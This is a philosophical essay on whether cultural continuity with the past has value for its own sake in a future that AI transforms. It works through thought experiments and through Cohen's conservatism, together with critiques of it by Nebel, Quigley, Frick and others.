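# Whether the continuity of human culture has value of its own when AI transforms the future

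## What the question asks and how to test it

A later culture is continuous with an earlier one when it has learned from the earlier one and carries it on. Italian is continuous with Latin in this way, and today's physics with Newton's. Hardly anyone doubts that cultural continuity is useful. Whether it also matters for its own sake is a question in the theory of value, the part of moral philosophy concerned with what makes one outcome better than another. Artificial intelligence has given the question a new form because machines may come to keep, use and extend what people have so far had to learn from each other.

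Two imaginary futures, each a thousand years ahead and with ten billion people, make the question concrete. In the first, Inheritance, people speak languages that grew out of today's. Some of them read *The Tale of Genji* or play the oud, and their mathematicians still use theorems that Emmy Noether proved. In the second, Fresh Start, everyone descends from a group of infants who grew up in a sheltered colony, where machines fed and protected them but taught them nothing. Over the centuries, they and their descendants made their own languages, music and mathematics, without knowing that anyone had done so before. (This break happens once, whereas Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, imagines one after every generation.) If the two histories contain the same number of lives, and each life goes as well for the person who lives it as its counterpart in the other history, is Inheritance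 still better?

### Kinds of value

Most reasons to be glad of an inheritance concern its usefulness. For example, nobody today has to rediscover that boiling water makes it safer to drink. Philosophers call the value a thing has as a means to something else instrumental value. The stipulation about welfare removes instrumental value from the comparison, because Fresh Start has medicine that works just as well, however its people came by it. The remaining question is about final value, the value a thing has for its own sake.

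Many authors write "intrinsic value" when they mean value for its own sake, which causes trouble. In the strict sense, intrinsic value is the value a thing has because of its internal properties alone, whatever its history and surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) recounts that in 1983 Christine Korsgaard separated the contrast between final and instrumental value from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic value. This distinction allows something to be good for its own sake because of how it relates to other things.

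*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) gives the example of an original painting, which people may value for its own sake partly because of its causal link to the artist, which a perfect copy lacks. In the same way, they may value a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, or a wilderness because humans have left it alone. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen grant that a wish to feel connected to Diana may explain how people came to value the dress, but they reject the sceptic's conclusion that the dress is therefore only a means to that feeling.

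Continuity is a relation between times. If, by coincidence, a moment in Fresh Start exactly matched one in Inheritance, everything strictly intrinsic to that moment would be the same in both futures, and only their pasts would differ. So if continuity has value of its own, that value cannot be intrinsic to any later moment. It could belong to the later culture because of its ancestry, as with the painting, or to the whole history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count among a thing's internal properties those it has through its relations to its own parts, such as a car's having four seats. The link between an earlier and a later culture is likewise internal to a history that contains both.

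Not everyone accepts that objects can have final value because of their relations. W. D. Ross held that only facts are valuable for their own sake, so he would presumably have attributed the painting's value to the fact that this artist painted it. The dispute matters little for continuity, because a follower of Ross can still say it is good that later people learned from earlier ones.

A more useful idea from the same period is G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Ross illustrated it with a virtuous person and a wicked person, only one of whom is happy, and thought it better for the virtuous person to be the happy one. Both arrangements contain the same virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness, and differ only in who is happy. Someone who prefers Inheritance, all else equal, makes the same kind of claim.

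### Holding welfare fixed

Comparing two worlds that differ in one respect has a well-known precedent in Moore's reply to Sidgwick. Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that nothing is good apart from its relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness, and that nobody would think it rational to make nature beautiful if no human being could ever contemplate it. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore imagined two worlds in which nobody has ever lived or ever will. One contains everything people most admire, such as mountains, sunsets and stars, in exquisite proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and if it is even slightly better, Sidgwick's principle is false. He conceded that in any actual choice some effects on conscious beings would matter more, but he needed to show only that beauty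 has some value when no greater good is affected.

The test for continuity also starts by holding welfare fixed. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) defines a welfarist as someone who thinks that outcomes cannot differ in value without differing in well-being. A welfarist must therefore judge the two futures equally good. Sidgwick would have reached the same conclusion, because later in his book he denies that the "objective relations of the conscious subject" are worth having apart from the consciousness that goes with them, and having learned from one's predecessors is such a relation. Anyone who still prefers Inheritance must disagree with both the welfarist and Sidgwick.

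Whether welfare can be held fixed depends on what welfare is. If it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, it can be, since the people of Fresh Start can enjoy themselves as much as anyone. If it consists in getting what one wants, they can have that too, because they cannot miss a past they have never heard of (earlier people who wanted their work to go on may be a different matter). But other theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. These things usually include knowledge, and a philosopher could well add knowing where one comes from, or belonging to a people with a past. On such a theory, everyone in Fresh Start lacks part of a good life, and the stipulation of equal welfare contradicts the rest of the story.

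One repair is to give them something in exchange, such as closer friendships, so that each life is again as good as its counterpart. But the futures would then differ in two respects, and a preference for Inheritance might only reflect a doubt that the friendships make up for the loss. The repair also assumes that friendship and knowledge of the past can be measured on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers deny that all goods can be measured this way. If they are right, there may be no amount of friendship that makes the lives exactly equal.

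It seems more instructive to ask whether such a theory treats continuity as good for someone or as simply good. The two can differ. Health is good for a villain, but one may doubt that it is a good thing that he is healthy. If belonging to a past is good for the people who belong to it, then continuity matters as part of their welfare. That may be true, and it may even be the most important thing about continuity, but it leaves open whether continuity has any value beyond its contribution to each person's welfare. The pair of futures is meant to test this further question, so the stipulation that lives in Fresh Start are just as good has to stand. Readers may accept the stipulation and still picture orphans, so an intuition in favour of Inheritance deserves somewhat less weight.

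### Holding achievement fixed

Even if the preference remains after the discount, it may have nothing to do with continuity. A passage near the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps explain why. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because the few thousand years of civilization so far may be a tiny fraction of what could follow.

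Two groups would agree with Parfit. Classical utilitarians would count the lost happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods", which Parfit lists as the sciences, the arts and moral progress. For this second group, extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements would have come in future centuries. Sidgwick himself did not share their view. He thought it reasonable to seek beauty and knowledge only so far as they serve happiness or the perfection of human existence.

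That complaint is not about inheritance. If the composers and scientists of Fresh Start achieve as much as those of Inheritance, people who value the ideal goods have what they wanted. But anyone who pictures the two futures probably imagines better music and deeper mathematics in Inheritance, because it had a head start of several thousand years. Their preference for Inheritance would then come from what Mogensen and others call perfectionism, the view that excellence in pursuits such as the arts and sciences, politics or sport is good in itself. To rule this out, the second stipulation is that both futures contain the same amount and quality of achievement.

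The same confusion can arise in other cases. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away people's ability to reason, so that they can no longer create art or make scientific discoveries. This would be dreadful, but the loss of ability is enough to explain why. We therefore cannot use the case to settle whether it would matter if equally able people started culture again.

Philosophers disagree about how to count achievement. Mogensen reads Parfit as ranking worlds by their peak achievement alone. Thomas Hurka, the main recent defender of perfectionism, criticises that rule and finds an average more plausible than a sum. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, whose career as a filmmaker would arguably have been a greater achievement had he retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. The test avoids this dispute by matching every work in Inheritance with one of equal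 merit in Fresh Start, made by someone equally gifted. The peak, average and total are then the same in both.

Repetition is harder to deal with. Hurka proposes that the first instance of an achievement, such as climbing a certain mountain or proving a certain theorem, is the most valuable, and that the value of repeats dwindles to nothing. Somebody in Fresh Start will prove that there are infinitely many primes, thousands of years after the Greeks did. On Hurka's principle, that proof is less valuable than the original, and Fresh Start may spend centuries on such repeats. But this loss comes from duplication. It would vanish if the people of Fresh Start happened to work on parts of mathematics that nobody had explored, even though they would be no more connected to the past than before. So the stipulation has to cover new achievements, with repeats counting for however much less one thinks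 is right.

Some achievements can exist only as responses to earlier ones. Fresh Start can have great poems but no great translation of Homer. Moral progress, which is on Parfit's own list, is another example, because it needs a starting point. We can pair the translation with a different work of equal merit. But a critic who rates the translation higher just because it reaches back to Homer has already counted continuity as part of achievement, and she should exclude it for this test. This is somewhat artificial, since judgements of artistic merit often do depend on what a work responds to, but it is the only way to see whether the connection itself matters.

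If Inheritance still seems better after both stipulations, the remaining difference is the value of continuity itself. On Moore's principle, the same continuity could add a good deal to a flourishing history and nothing to a wretched one. Its value may also be real but too small to outweigh much human happiness, which is roughly what Moore conceded about unseen beauty.

### Record and practice

So far "carrying on a culture" has covered both keeping its record and continuing its practice, but one can survive without the other. The record of a culture is its stored products, such as texts, recordings, buildings and data. Its practice is the living activity in which participants learn, use, judge and change what they inherited. Egyptian hieroglyphic texts survived after the practice of reading them had died out, and nobody could read them for some fourteen centuries, until Champollion deciphered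 them in 1822. An oral tradition, by contrast, continues through practice and leaves hardly any record.

The distinction affects how we should judge Fresh Start. Suppose a complete archive of human culture is buried under the colony and nobody ever finds it. Mogensen points out that a philosopher could in principle rank whole worlds partly by how long valuable things last in them, and on such a ranking the archive counts in Fresh Start's favour. But it provides no continuity in the sense defined above, because nobody has learned anything from it.

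Culture accumulates through practice, mostly by teaching and imitation. A learner copies a more experienced person, who slows down, points and corrects. If the copying is accurate enough, the next learner can start near where the last one stopped, and when somebody finds a better way, others copy that as well. After many generations, people have tools and ideas that none of them could have invented alone. A student can now learn in a year the calculus that Newton, Leibniz and their successors took well over a century to put in order. Much of this knowledge passes only from person to person, such as how hard to press the bow on the string or when a proof has enough detail. Writing greatly extends the process, but only among people who can read. The people in Fresh Start have also taught and copied each other since the colony began, so accumulation cannot be what it lacks, but its chain of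 teachers and learners does not reach back to us.

Until recently, any society that wanted to keep its arts and sciences had to train people in them. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could end that need. The industrial revolution mechanized weaving, but people still had to learn to build and repair the looms. If AI systems can do research, compose and translate as well as people can, welfare and achievement could both stay high while fewer and fewer people learn to do any of these things. Finneron-Burns discusses the extreme case, in which an AI civilization carries on human learning after there are no humans left. No real choice will satisfy the two stipulations exactly, but real choices will come closer as AI becomes more capable. As they do, the usual argument for teaching a language or a science, that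 people would live worse or achieve less without it, will become weaker.

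## Replacing a good thing with a better one: Cohen's college and statue

Someone might want to keep a language or a science simply because it is good and already exists, even if people could live and achieve just as well without it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011), an essay he finished shortly before he died in 2009. He called the attitude conservatism, although he remained a socialist, and described it as a bias towards keeping valuable things even when more valuable ones could replace them.

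One of Cohen's examples is All Souls, his own Oxford college. He thinks the college should refuse a reform that would make it better at promoting research but destroy its identity. Another example is a fine statue that someone could replace with a slightly better one, but only by destroying the first.

Cohen starts from the idea that a thing with value of its own deserves cherishing, and that a person who cherishes a thing has some reason to regret its destruction as such. If a statue is destroyed and replaced with a better one, someone who cares only about how much value there is has no such reason, because the better statue more than makes up for the loss. In a passage quoted in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021), Cohen concludes that anyone who happily makes the swap treats the first statue as having only "the merely instrumental value of being a vessel of aesthetic value".

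Cohen's word "happily" leaves room for some swaps. If the replacement is good enough, making it may be right, but there is still something to lament. He rejects the view that a valuable thing matters only for the value it contains. Classical utilitarians hold this view about happiness. Moore seems committed to it about beauty, since on his view we could have a duty to destroy a beautiful painting whenever that made way for a somewhat better one.

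Cohen grants that the swap would increase the amount of value. His argument bears only indirectly on the comparison of Inheritance with Fresh Start, because he is claiming something about what people have reason to do, and the comparison is about which future is better. To apply his argument, we need to know why people have reason to keep the statue, and whether that reason depends on something that would also make a future better.

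### Particular value and personal value

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. We can value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first with Michelangelo's *David*, whose value does not depend on anyone's relation to it, and the second with the dress a bride keeps after her wedding. The dress may be ordinary, but a finer one would be no substitute because it would have no history with her.

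Both kinds of valuing apply to cultures. A linguist in Osaka may think Welsh is worth keeping as the particular language it is. A Welsh speaker may agree and also want to keep it because it is hers. If continuity gives everyone a reason to hope for one future over another, the linguist's reason is the more promising one, because it doesn't depend on the language being one's own.

Pugh and his co-authors doubt that this reason is very strong on its own. They imagine that Michelangelo carved *David* from a unique material and could destroy it to make an even better statue, *Eve*. Cohen would say he should not. In a second version, there is enough material left to make *Eve* without destroying *David*. As soon as Michelangelo finishes *Eve*, he thinks of something better still, which he can make only by destroying *Eve*. The case for destroying *Eve* seems much better than the case for destroying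 *David*, although both statues exist. Pugh and his co-authors attribute the difference to the long history that ties people to *David*. If they are right, much of the resistance to replacing a culture may come from our history with it, and rather little from the fact that it exists.

### Three principles

Nebel sorts the possible justifications into three principles. The first, which he finds in Cohen, is existential conservatism: if an existing thing has non-instrumental value, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Cohen himself wrote "intrinsic value", but Nebel, like Frick, thinks the principle should also cover things such as Princess Diana's dress. (McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, uses the name differently, for an appreciative stance towards the given world.)

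Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not merely about their value, but does not think the principle follows. Suppose you lose one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another with the same kind and amount of value. You can care about the dresses for their own sake and still have little to regret. Quigley (2024) makes a similar point in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, using an example adapted from Samuel Scheffler. A painter cares about particular paintings and has no interest in maximizing the total value of art, yet she might destroy one of her own to make a new one that she knows will be less good.

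The principle also seems to cover too much. Sandcastles and pavement drawings can be beautiful, but we have no reason to preserve them for ever. One could reply that a pavement drawing gets part of its value from being temporary. Nebel answers that anyone who lets it go for that reason cares more about its value than about the drawing, which is the attitude Cohen criticised. Sensory pleasure is another difficulty, because a pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, yet nobody has reason to keep it when a slightly more pleasant one is available.

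Nebel's last objection concerns things that are already gone. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Suppose scholars find a version that turns out to be a forgery by Averroes, and they could get Aristotle's book back by destroying it. He thinks they would have reason to do so, but existential conservatism favours keeping the forgery, because it exists. Or suppose All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and the fellows could undo all this immediately afterwards. Cohen would surely want them to, but his principle supports only keeping the changed college.

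Quigley objects that these examples are not a proper test, which would need a replacement at least as good as the original. Aristotle's book is plausibly better than the forgery, and the old college better than the record label, so anyone who wants more value would also restore the originals. Quigley still thinks a conservative should want the original back when the replacement is at least as good, though he admits that some defenders of Cohen may not share this intuition.

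The second principle is Scheffler's attitudinal conservatism, on which we have reason to preserve something if we value it and it is worth valuing, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Valuing a thing in this sense includes being attached to it, and Scheffler holds that attachment requires acquaintance. Nobody is acquainted with a statue that does not yet exist, which explains the bias towards what we have. The principle also fits the earlier cases fairly well. We value the pavement drawing partly because it will fade, we are not attached to particular sensations, and we may still be attached to the old All Souls when the new one opens.

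Nebel finds this principle more plausible but incomplete. He does not value opera or Slavic literature, yet he thinks it would be wrong to let them disappear if he could easily prevent it. We also have reason to save great works that nobody appreciates and wildernesses that nobody has seen. The acquaintance requirement fits cultures especially badly, because many people value parts of their heritage that ended before they were born. If picturing the past is enough for attachment, picturing some future thing might be enough too, and the principle would no longer favour old things over imagined ones.

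### Attachment as the whole explanation

Quigley accepts that last consequence. He replaces acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees and grows with time and attention. People are usually most familiar with what surrounds them, less so with what they have lost, and hardly at all with what they only imagine. But someone who has spent years designing a dream house may be so attached to it that it would be better to build her that house than a slightly better one. So for Quigley, the same kind of reason can support keeping, restoring and sometimes even creating a thing. He also thinks the thing need not be valuable in itself, and cites Cohen's fondness for an old pencil eraser.

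Quigley thinks we should give attachment some weight, instead of training ourselves out of it, partly because breaking an attachment is painful. Quigley also draws on a third idea in Cohen's essay, that we must accept some things as given, and reads it as advice about contentment. A person who is always ready to trade in her home, friends and work for better ones may end up less happy than someone who is satisfied with what she has, even if most of the trades succeed.

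This explains much of ordinary conservatism, including why the wish to restore a lost thing is strong at first and weakens over the years. But it gives little reason to prefer Inheritance, because the pain of losing a familiar culture lowers the welfare of those who lose it, and the comparison already holds welfare equal. Quigley also allows that accepting the given could be good in itself, as a virtue, but the people of Fresh Start could show that virtue too by being content with their own songs.

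### Whether things can go well or badly for a culture

Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, depends on an idea of value different from Moore's. On Moore's view, goodness is somewhat like mass. Replacing a good thing with an equally good one loses no goodness, just as replacing a three-gram object with another of three grams loses no mass. Nebel thinks people are a clear counterexample. A person has what Nebel calls status-value, which means she is worth caring about for her own sake. What is good for her is also distinct from what is good for anyone else, so a benefit to a newcomer does not give back what the first person lost.

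He extends this beyond people. If lasting longer would be good for a thing with status-value, we have a reason to keep it, even if something at least as worth caring about could replace it. The bias towards existing things then follows from a claim many philosophers accept about people, that it cannot be better for someone to exist than never to have existed. Destroying a statue is bad for that statue, but failing to make a new one is not bad for anything, because there is no statue for it to be bad for.

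The two conditions exclude some awkward cases. Pleasure is good for people, but nothing is good for pleasure in a way that we should care about. Wiping away a pavement drawing too early may be bad for the drawing, but lasting for ever need not be good for it. Survival might be good for the Nazi Party, but the principle does not support preserving the party because it is not worth caring about for its own sake.

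To apply the principle to culture, we need to know whether anything can be good or bad for a language or a musical tradition. Nebel doesn't settle which things have a good, but he describes several possible answers. On the narrowest view, only sentient beings have a good, so "This is bad for Welsh" would be a loose way of saying that it is bad for people who speak Welsh or would have enjoyed it. On Richard Kraut's broader view, living things, artefacts and purposeful activities also have a good, and whatever helps them achieve their purpose is good for them. Violin-making and mathematics fit this description, but a whole culture fits less well because it has no single purpose. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's still broader view, things can be good even for an inanimate object that nobody made.

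The strongest case for including cultures is probably their resemblance to ecosystems, which Nebel would like to include. A language, its songs and its jokes depend on each other, and we can tell whether they are healthy or failing without asking how happy anyone is. A language is failing if children stop learning it, even if they are delighted with the one they learn instead. But the comparison does not settle whether we should care about a language's health apart from the people who speak it, because someone who doubts that a forest has a good of its own will also doubt that a language does.

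It is also hard to say what would be good for a culture. Latin's change into Italian was a slow death if a language does well by staying the same, but a great success if it does well by having speakers who adapt it to their lives. Nor does every traditional practice seem to have status-value. Few people would now think foot-binding worth caring about for its own sake, despite its long tradition. The principle could therefore protect some practices within a culture without protecting the whole.

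If things can be good or bad for a culture, however, Nebel's principle has an advantage over the other two. The assumption of equal welfare covers only people, so Fresh Start could still be worse than Inheritance for the old culture. The new culture does not exist in Inheritance, but on Nebel's view that is not bad for it.

### The order in which cultures arrive

Under existential conservatism, which culture we should keep can depend on which came first. Suppose that culture A is worth 100, culture B is worth 108, and whichever already exists gets a bonus of 10. If A came first, it would count for 110 and we should keep it, even though B is worth more without the bonus. The size of the bonus is only illustrative, since Cohen declined to say how much weight a conservative reason should have. *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), a post on the Crooked Timber blog, quotes him comparing philosophers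 to cooks who care more about the ingredients of a cake than about the proportions.

If A exists, it counts for 110 against B's 108, so people should keep A. If B exists, it counts for 118 against A's 100, so people should keep B. The existing culture should stay unless its rival is better by more than 10. These two differ by only 8, so whichever comes first should stay.

Now suppose B is a culture that AI systems have made. People who live with A have a conservative reason to refuse B, even though it is better. But if B takes over anyway, through conquest, accident or inattention, the same principle will give people a reason not to bring A back. Pugh and his co-authors note that the bias is relative to a point in time. Quigley reports that Cohen accepted this consequence but considered it a shortcoming, and looked to personal value for a remedy. Existential conservatism therefore cannot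 support a lasting preference for human-made culture over machine-made culture.

The order in which cultures arrive can also leave people worse off. Suppose a third culture, C, is worth 116. People who still have A should move to C, because A counts for only 110, but people who have drifted into B should stay there, because B counts for 118. A society that drifted into a small improvement would therefore reject a larger one that it would have accepted before the drift.

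If the bonus depends on attachment, as Quigley proposes, the result is slightly different. On the day B replaces A, people may still be fully attached to A and not at all to B. A then counts for 110 and B for 108, so they should restore A. But A's lead soon disappears. When its bonus has fallen to 9 and B's has risen to 1, both count for 109, and after that there is no case for restoring A.

This doesn't help someone who compares Inheritance and Fresh Start from outside, because a thousand years from now each future has its own existing culture, and each culture gets its own bonus. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (O'Brien 2021) offers a case that compares whole histories. O'Brien imagines time without beginning or end, and two histories that each contain one valuable thing. In the first, the thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the second, it comes into existence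 at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists equally long in both, but only the first history contains a loss. O'Brien argues that Cohen's own examples do not favour conservatism over standard views, but that a preference for the second history would favour conservatism over a wide range of those views.

Quigley grants that the case isolates a conservative intuition but doubts the intuition is strong enough to explain everyday conservatism. Cohen thought every sane person was conservative to some degree, but a person who sees no difference between the two histories does not seem insane.

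People who do have the intuition have a reason to prefer Inheritance, because a culture ends in Fresh Start. But this is a reason to regret the end of the old culture, not the new culture's ignorance of it. If the old culture had survived on another continent, out of contact with the colony, nothing would have ended, but the colonists would still have learned nothing from their predecessors.

### The charge of bias

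Someone who would keep A if A existed and B if B existed may be suspected of status quo bias, a preference for things just because they are already that way. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *The reversal test* explains that the test applies to changes along a continuous scale. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, she has to explain why the present amount is about right. LessWrong's entry *reversal test* quotes their rationale, which is that when a quantity could take many values and only a few are even locally best, it would be surprising if the actual value happened to be one of them.

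If someone thinks it would be bad for AI systems to compose either more or less of the world's music than they do now, she needs a reason to think the current share is about right. The disruption of changing it might be such a reason in practice, but not in a comparison that holds welfare and achievement fixed. Replacing one thing with another is not a change in one quantity, but we can still ask whether someone who has A should swap it for B, and whether someone who has B should swap it for A. A Cohen-style conservative will refuse both times.

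Cohen thought Bostrom and Ord's test did not apply to him. They ask whether a change would have good consequences overall, and they leave room for other moral considerations. Cohen already concedes that the swap would produce more value. This answers the charge as they state it, but his main evidence for his principle is how people react to the statue and the college. If status quo bias produces those reactions, they are poor evidence for any principle, whether or not it concerns consequences.

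In an earlier paper, *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Nebel argues that the bias can be perfectly rational. He thinks theories that base rational preference on a person's own attitudes cannot plausibly condemn it, and an objective theory might even endorse it when the existing things are valuable. Bostrom and Ord also accept that a preference for the status quo can often meet their challenge. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) instead argues that certain features of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly justify conserving it, so there is no need to defend a bias towards whatever exists.

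The *Eve* example is some further evidence against the charge. People who simply prefer things as they are should want to keep the newly finished *Eve* as much as *David*, yet many people would be readier to give up *Eve*. This suggests they are responding to history, though they may just prefer what is familiar.

### Respect for heritage

If history is what matters, a consequentialist, who judges actions by how much value they produce, may see no need for a conservative principle. Sass points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that consequentialists can count historical significance as a source of final value. The pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, for example, may be worth more than an identical pen because of its history. In many of Cohen's examples, then, the original may be more valuable than its replacement. In the numerical example,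 A's history would already be part of its 100 points, so adding 10 for being old would count it twice.

Sass tries to answer this by comparing two buildings of equal total value. The old one is valuable for its history and beauty, while the new one would be valuable as a convenient and productive office. It seems fitting to regret destroying the old building more than never putting up the new one. If so, we might also keep the old one even if the new one would be better by a thousandth of a unit of value. A consequentialist can reply that anyone who judges this way secretly rates the old building higher. Sass nevertheless suggests that our reasons to preserve historic things may be stronger than their value warrants, because we owe respect to a heritage or because it is virtuous to have the right connection with one.

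Being irreplaceable is not enough to make a thing part of a heritage worth respecting. Every pebble on a beach is irreplaceable in the sense that no other has its exact history. The philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes, on whom Sass draws, argues that many kinds of irreplaceability have no moral importance, and notes that every object has some causal connection with past events. Sass therefore narrows the claim to things that put people in touch with a cultural and historical heritage. His example is the original *Guernica*, which connects viewers with Picasso's genius and arguably with the Spanish Civil War, whereas a reproduction does not.

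This is the closest of the proposed grounds to cultural continuity, because it values a connection with the past. It also distinguishes A from B better than mere existence does. A culture that AI systems invented last week, without drawing on anything earlier, would hardly connect anyone with a past, so people would have much less reason to defend it against A. But an AI-made culture would have a history after some centuries, and if its makers had learned from A, it might connect people with A's past from the start.

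The people of Fresh Start also have a heritage by the time of the comparison. It goes back to the colony, whereas the heritage of Inheritance goes back beyond Murasaki Shikibu, who wrote *The Tale of Genji*. Respect for heritage gives each people reason to look after what it has. It does not show that a longer connection with the past is better than a shorter one, which we would also have to believe to conclude that Inheritance is better.

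### Improving a thing without replacing it

Cohen thought his view counted against some ways of improving human beings. He found the idea of a man gradually replacing his defective flesh with perfect artificial parts ghastly. He also said he would not want to remove all our bad traits, because traits such as envy are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. Pugh and his co-authors develop this into an argument against human enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to improve people beyond good health. They think this argument is better than the claim that enhancement is unnatural, because it does not require human nature to be special. On this argument, human nature is worth keeping because it is valuable and is the nature we have.

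They conclude that the argument fails as a general objection to enhancement. Other values can outweigh a conservative reason, and Cohen held that justice always does. If some people have worse natural talents through bad luck, his egalitarianism might even require enhancing them. Some enhancements also conserve existing goods, as when a drug that prevents ageing preserves a person's memory and hearing, or a man takes a pill to curb his envy because he wants to save his marriage. Improving a thing also differs from replacing it. Hoping that one's husband will become less envious is compatible with loving him, while leaving him for someone more charming is disloyal.

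The same distinction limits what Cohen can say about culture. He wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly the same. The college could move from quills to typewriters to computers and still be All Souls, but turning the chapel into a gym would threaten that identity. Pugh and his co-authors call a change organic when it does not break people's sense of a shared heritage, and they admit that the idea is hard to make precise. Speed does not determine whether a change is organic. An incongruous glass tower in the main quad would be just as intrusive if it took fifty years to build, whereas electricians could wire the college in a week without doing any harm. We therefore cannot tell from how fast AI enters an art or a science whether it is improving the practice or replacing it.

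Even organic change can add up to the loss of what a conservative wanted to keep. Children in Italy learned to speak from their elders in every generation from Cicero's time to the present, and probably none of them noticed a break. Yet no child there now grows up speaking as Cicero did. This outcome would satisfy a Roman who only wanted later people to learn from earlier ones, but not one who wanted to conserve Latin.

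## Generations that know nothing of those before them

Frick closes his essay by imagining human beings who live as mayflies do. Each generation dies out before the next is born and leaves no trace, so the next one starts from nothing and never finds out that anyone came before. The species survives, Frick writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". The first Roman would get nothing he wanted in this case, since he asked only that later people learn from earlier ones.

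Hume considered a similar case in his eighteenth-century essay on government, *Of the Original Contract*. He imagined that each human generation died all at once and was replaced by the next, as happens with silkworms and butterflies. He thought such people could agree on any constitution they liked, without regard to their ancestors' laws. But because real people are born and die every hour, he argued, newcomers have to accept the constitution they find if the state is to be stable.

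Hume's point is about usefulness. To find out whether Frick's people lack anything of final value, we can test them the same way as Fresh Start. Their history, which we can call Mayfly, runs for twenty generations alongside twenty generations of Inheritance. As in Fresh Start, machines raise the infants and teach them nothing.

### Equal lives and equal works

Only the founders grow up without parents in Fresh Start, whereas everyone does in Mayfly, and nobody there ever meets a grandchild. Unusually close ties among those who grow up together might make up for this. But a happy world of orphans is harder to imagine, so we should discount the intuition against Mayfly more than the one against Fresh Start.

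It is harder to imagine such generations achieving as much as generations that inherit a culture. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Burke described society as a partnership in science, art and virtue whose ends "cannot be obtained in many generations", and which therefore joins the living to the dead and the unborn. If he is right, a single generation working alone will not get far. Even a language may take more than one generation to develop. Deaf children who came together in Nicaraguan schools from the late 1970s created a new sign language, but much of its grammar came from younger children who had learned the language from older ones.

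The people of Mayfly would have to be much more gifted than the people of Inheritance. Suppose each generation in Inheritance adds one unit of mathematics to what it received. To match its counterpart, the twentieth Mayfly generation has to produce twenty units in one lifetime. All twenty generations together have to produce 210 units, of which 190 repeat the work of earlier generations and 20 are the same discoveries that Inheritance makes. The test requires only that the people of Mayfly achieve no less than those of Inheritance, though one could argue that they achieve more, since proving everything from scratch is a greater feat.

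In any real world, then, isolation would be harmful mainly because people would live worse and accomplish little. If we imagine isolation without those harms, Finneron-Burns has a plausible suggestion about what would still be lost. She reads Frick as caring about people's connections to past and future people, and their knowledge of them.

Whether a generation carries on an earlier culture is separate from whether it has a sense of the past. Suppose the machines teach each Mayfly generation the best proofs and songs of the one before, but never mention where they came from. Its members would be carrying on an earlier culture without knowing it, much as most people who write a zero don't know where it came from. If the machines instead gave each generation a detailed but invented history, its members would have a vivid sense of the past but no connection with the real one.

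The second arrangement seems worse, though deception might be enough to explain that. But if the invented history happened to be accurate in every detail, nobody would be mistaken about anything, and these people would still have learned nothing from their predecessors. Anyone who thinks this group would still lack something the first group has must value the connection itself. I suspect many people would think so, but with much less conviction than they felt when they first heard about the mayflies.

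### From final value to survival

Frick's closing case follows a longer argument about why humanity should survive. The first of the two reasons he compares is that more people would get to live happy lives. If that were the whole reason, it would make no difference whether many trillions of people lived all at once and then died out, or the same number lived over a far longer period. Many people also have what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. For them, extra happy lives are no reason to keep humanity going.

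The other reason, which Frick defends, is that humanity has final value, as cultures, great works of art and wonders of nature do. Frick holds that humanity has this value because human beings can use complex language, reason, respond to moral considerations, and make and enjoy art and science, and because they have a sense of history.

One response to a thing with final value is to want as much of it as possible. Frick points out that we can also cherish, protect, respect or savour it, and that none of these other responses commits us to wanting more instances. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza. Someone who values it will want it to be there for future visitors but need not want a second Sphinx.

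Valuing something generally includes wanting it to last. Scheffler, in a 2007 essay on immigration and culture that Frick cites, asks what it could mean to value things but, in general, see no reason to sustain them. If a man says he values his friendship with his sister but would not mind if it ended tomorrow, we have good grounds to doubt him, though he can value it without wanting more sisters. Cohen thought much the same about cherishing. There are exceptions, such as the pavement drawing, but humanity is not obviously better for being brief. Frick concludes that we have reason to ensure that humanity lasts, and that this gives us no reason to make it more numerous at any one time.

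He also limits the conclusion to a reason to keep humanity flourishing, rather than to have it "grimly" soldier on. He thinks this reason would presumably be outweighed or cancelled if future lives were not worth living.

The argument so far does not involve learning from earlier people. If "humanity" means the species, Mayfly fully satisfies Frick's reason, because the species lasts just as long there as in Inheritance. His comment on the case suggests that he means more than the species, but to conclude that Mayfly is worse, he needs the further premise that the links between generations are part of what gives humanity its value. His list of valuable capacities includes a sense of history, which supports that premise a little, but people with an invented history could have that sense too.

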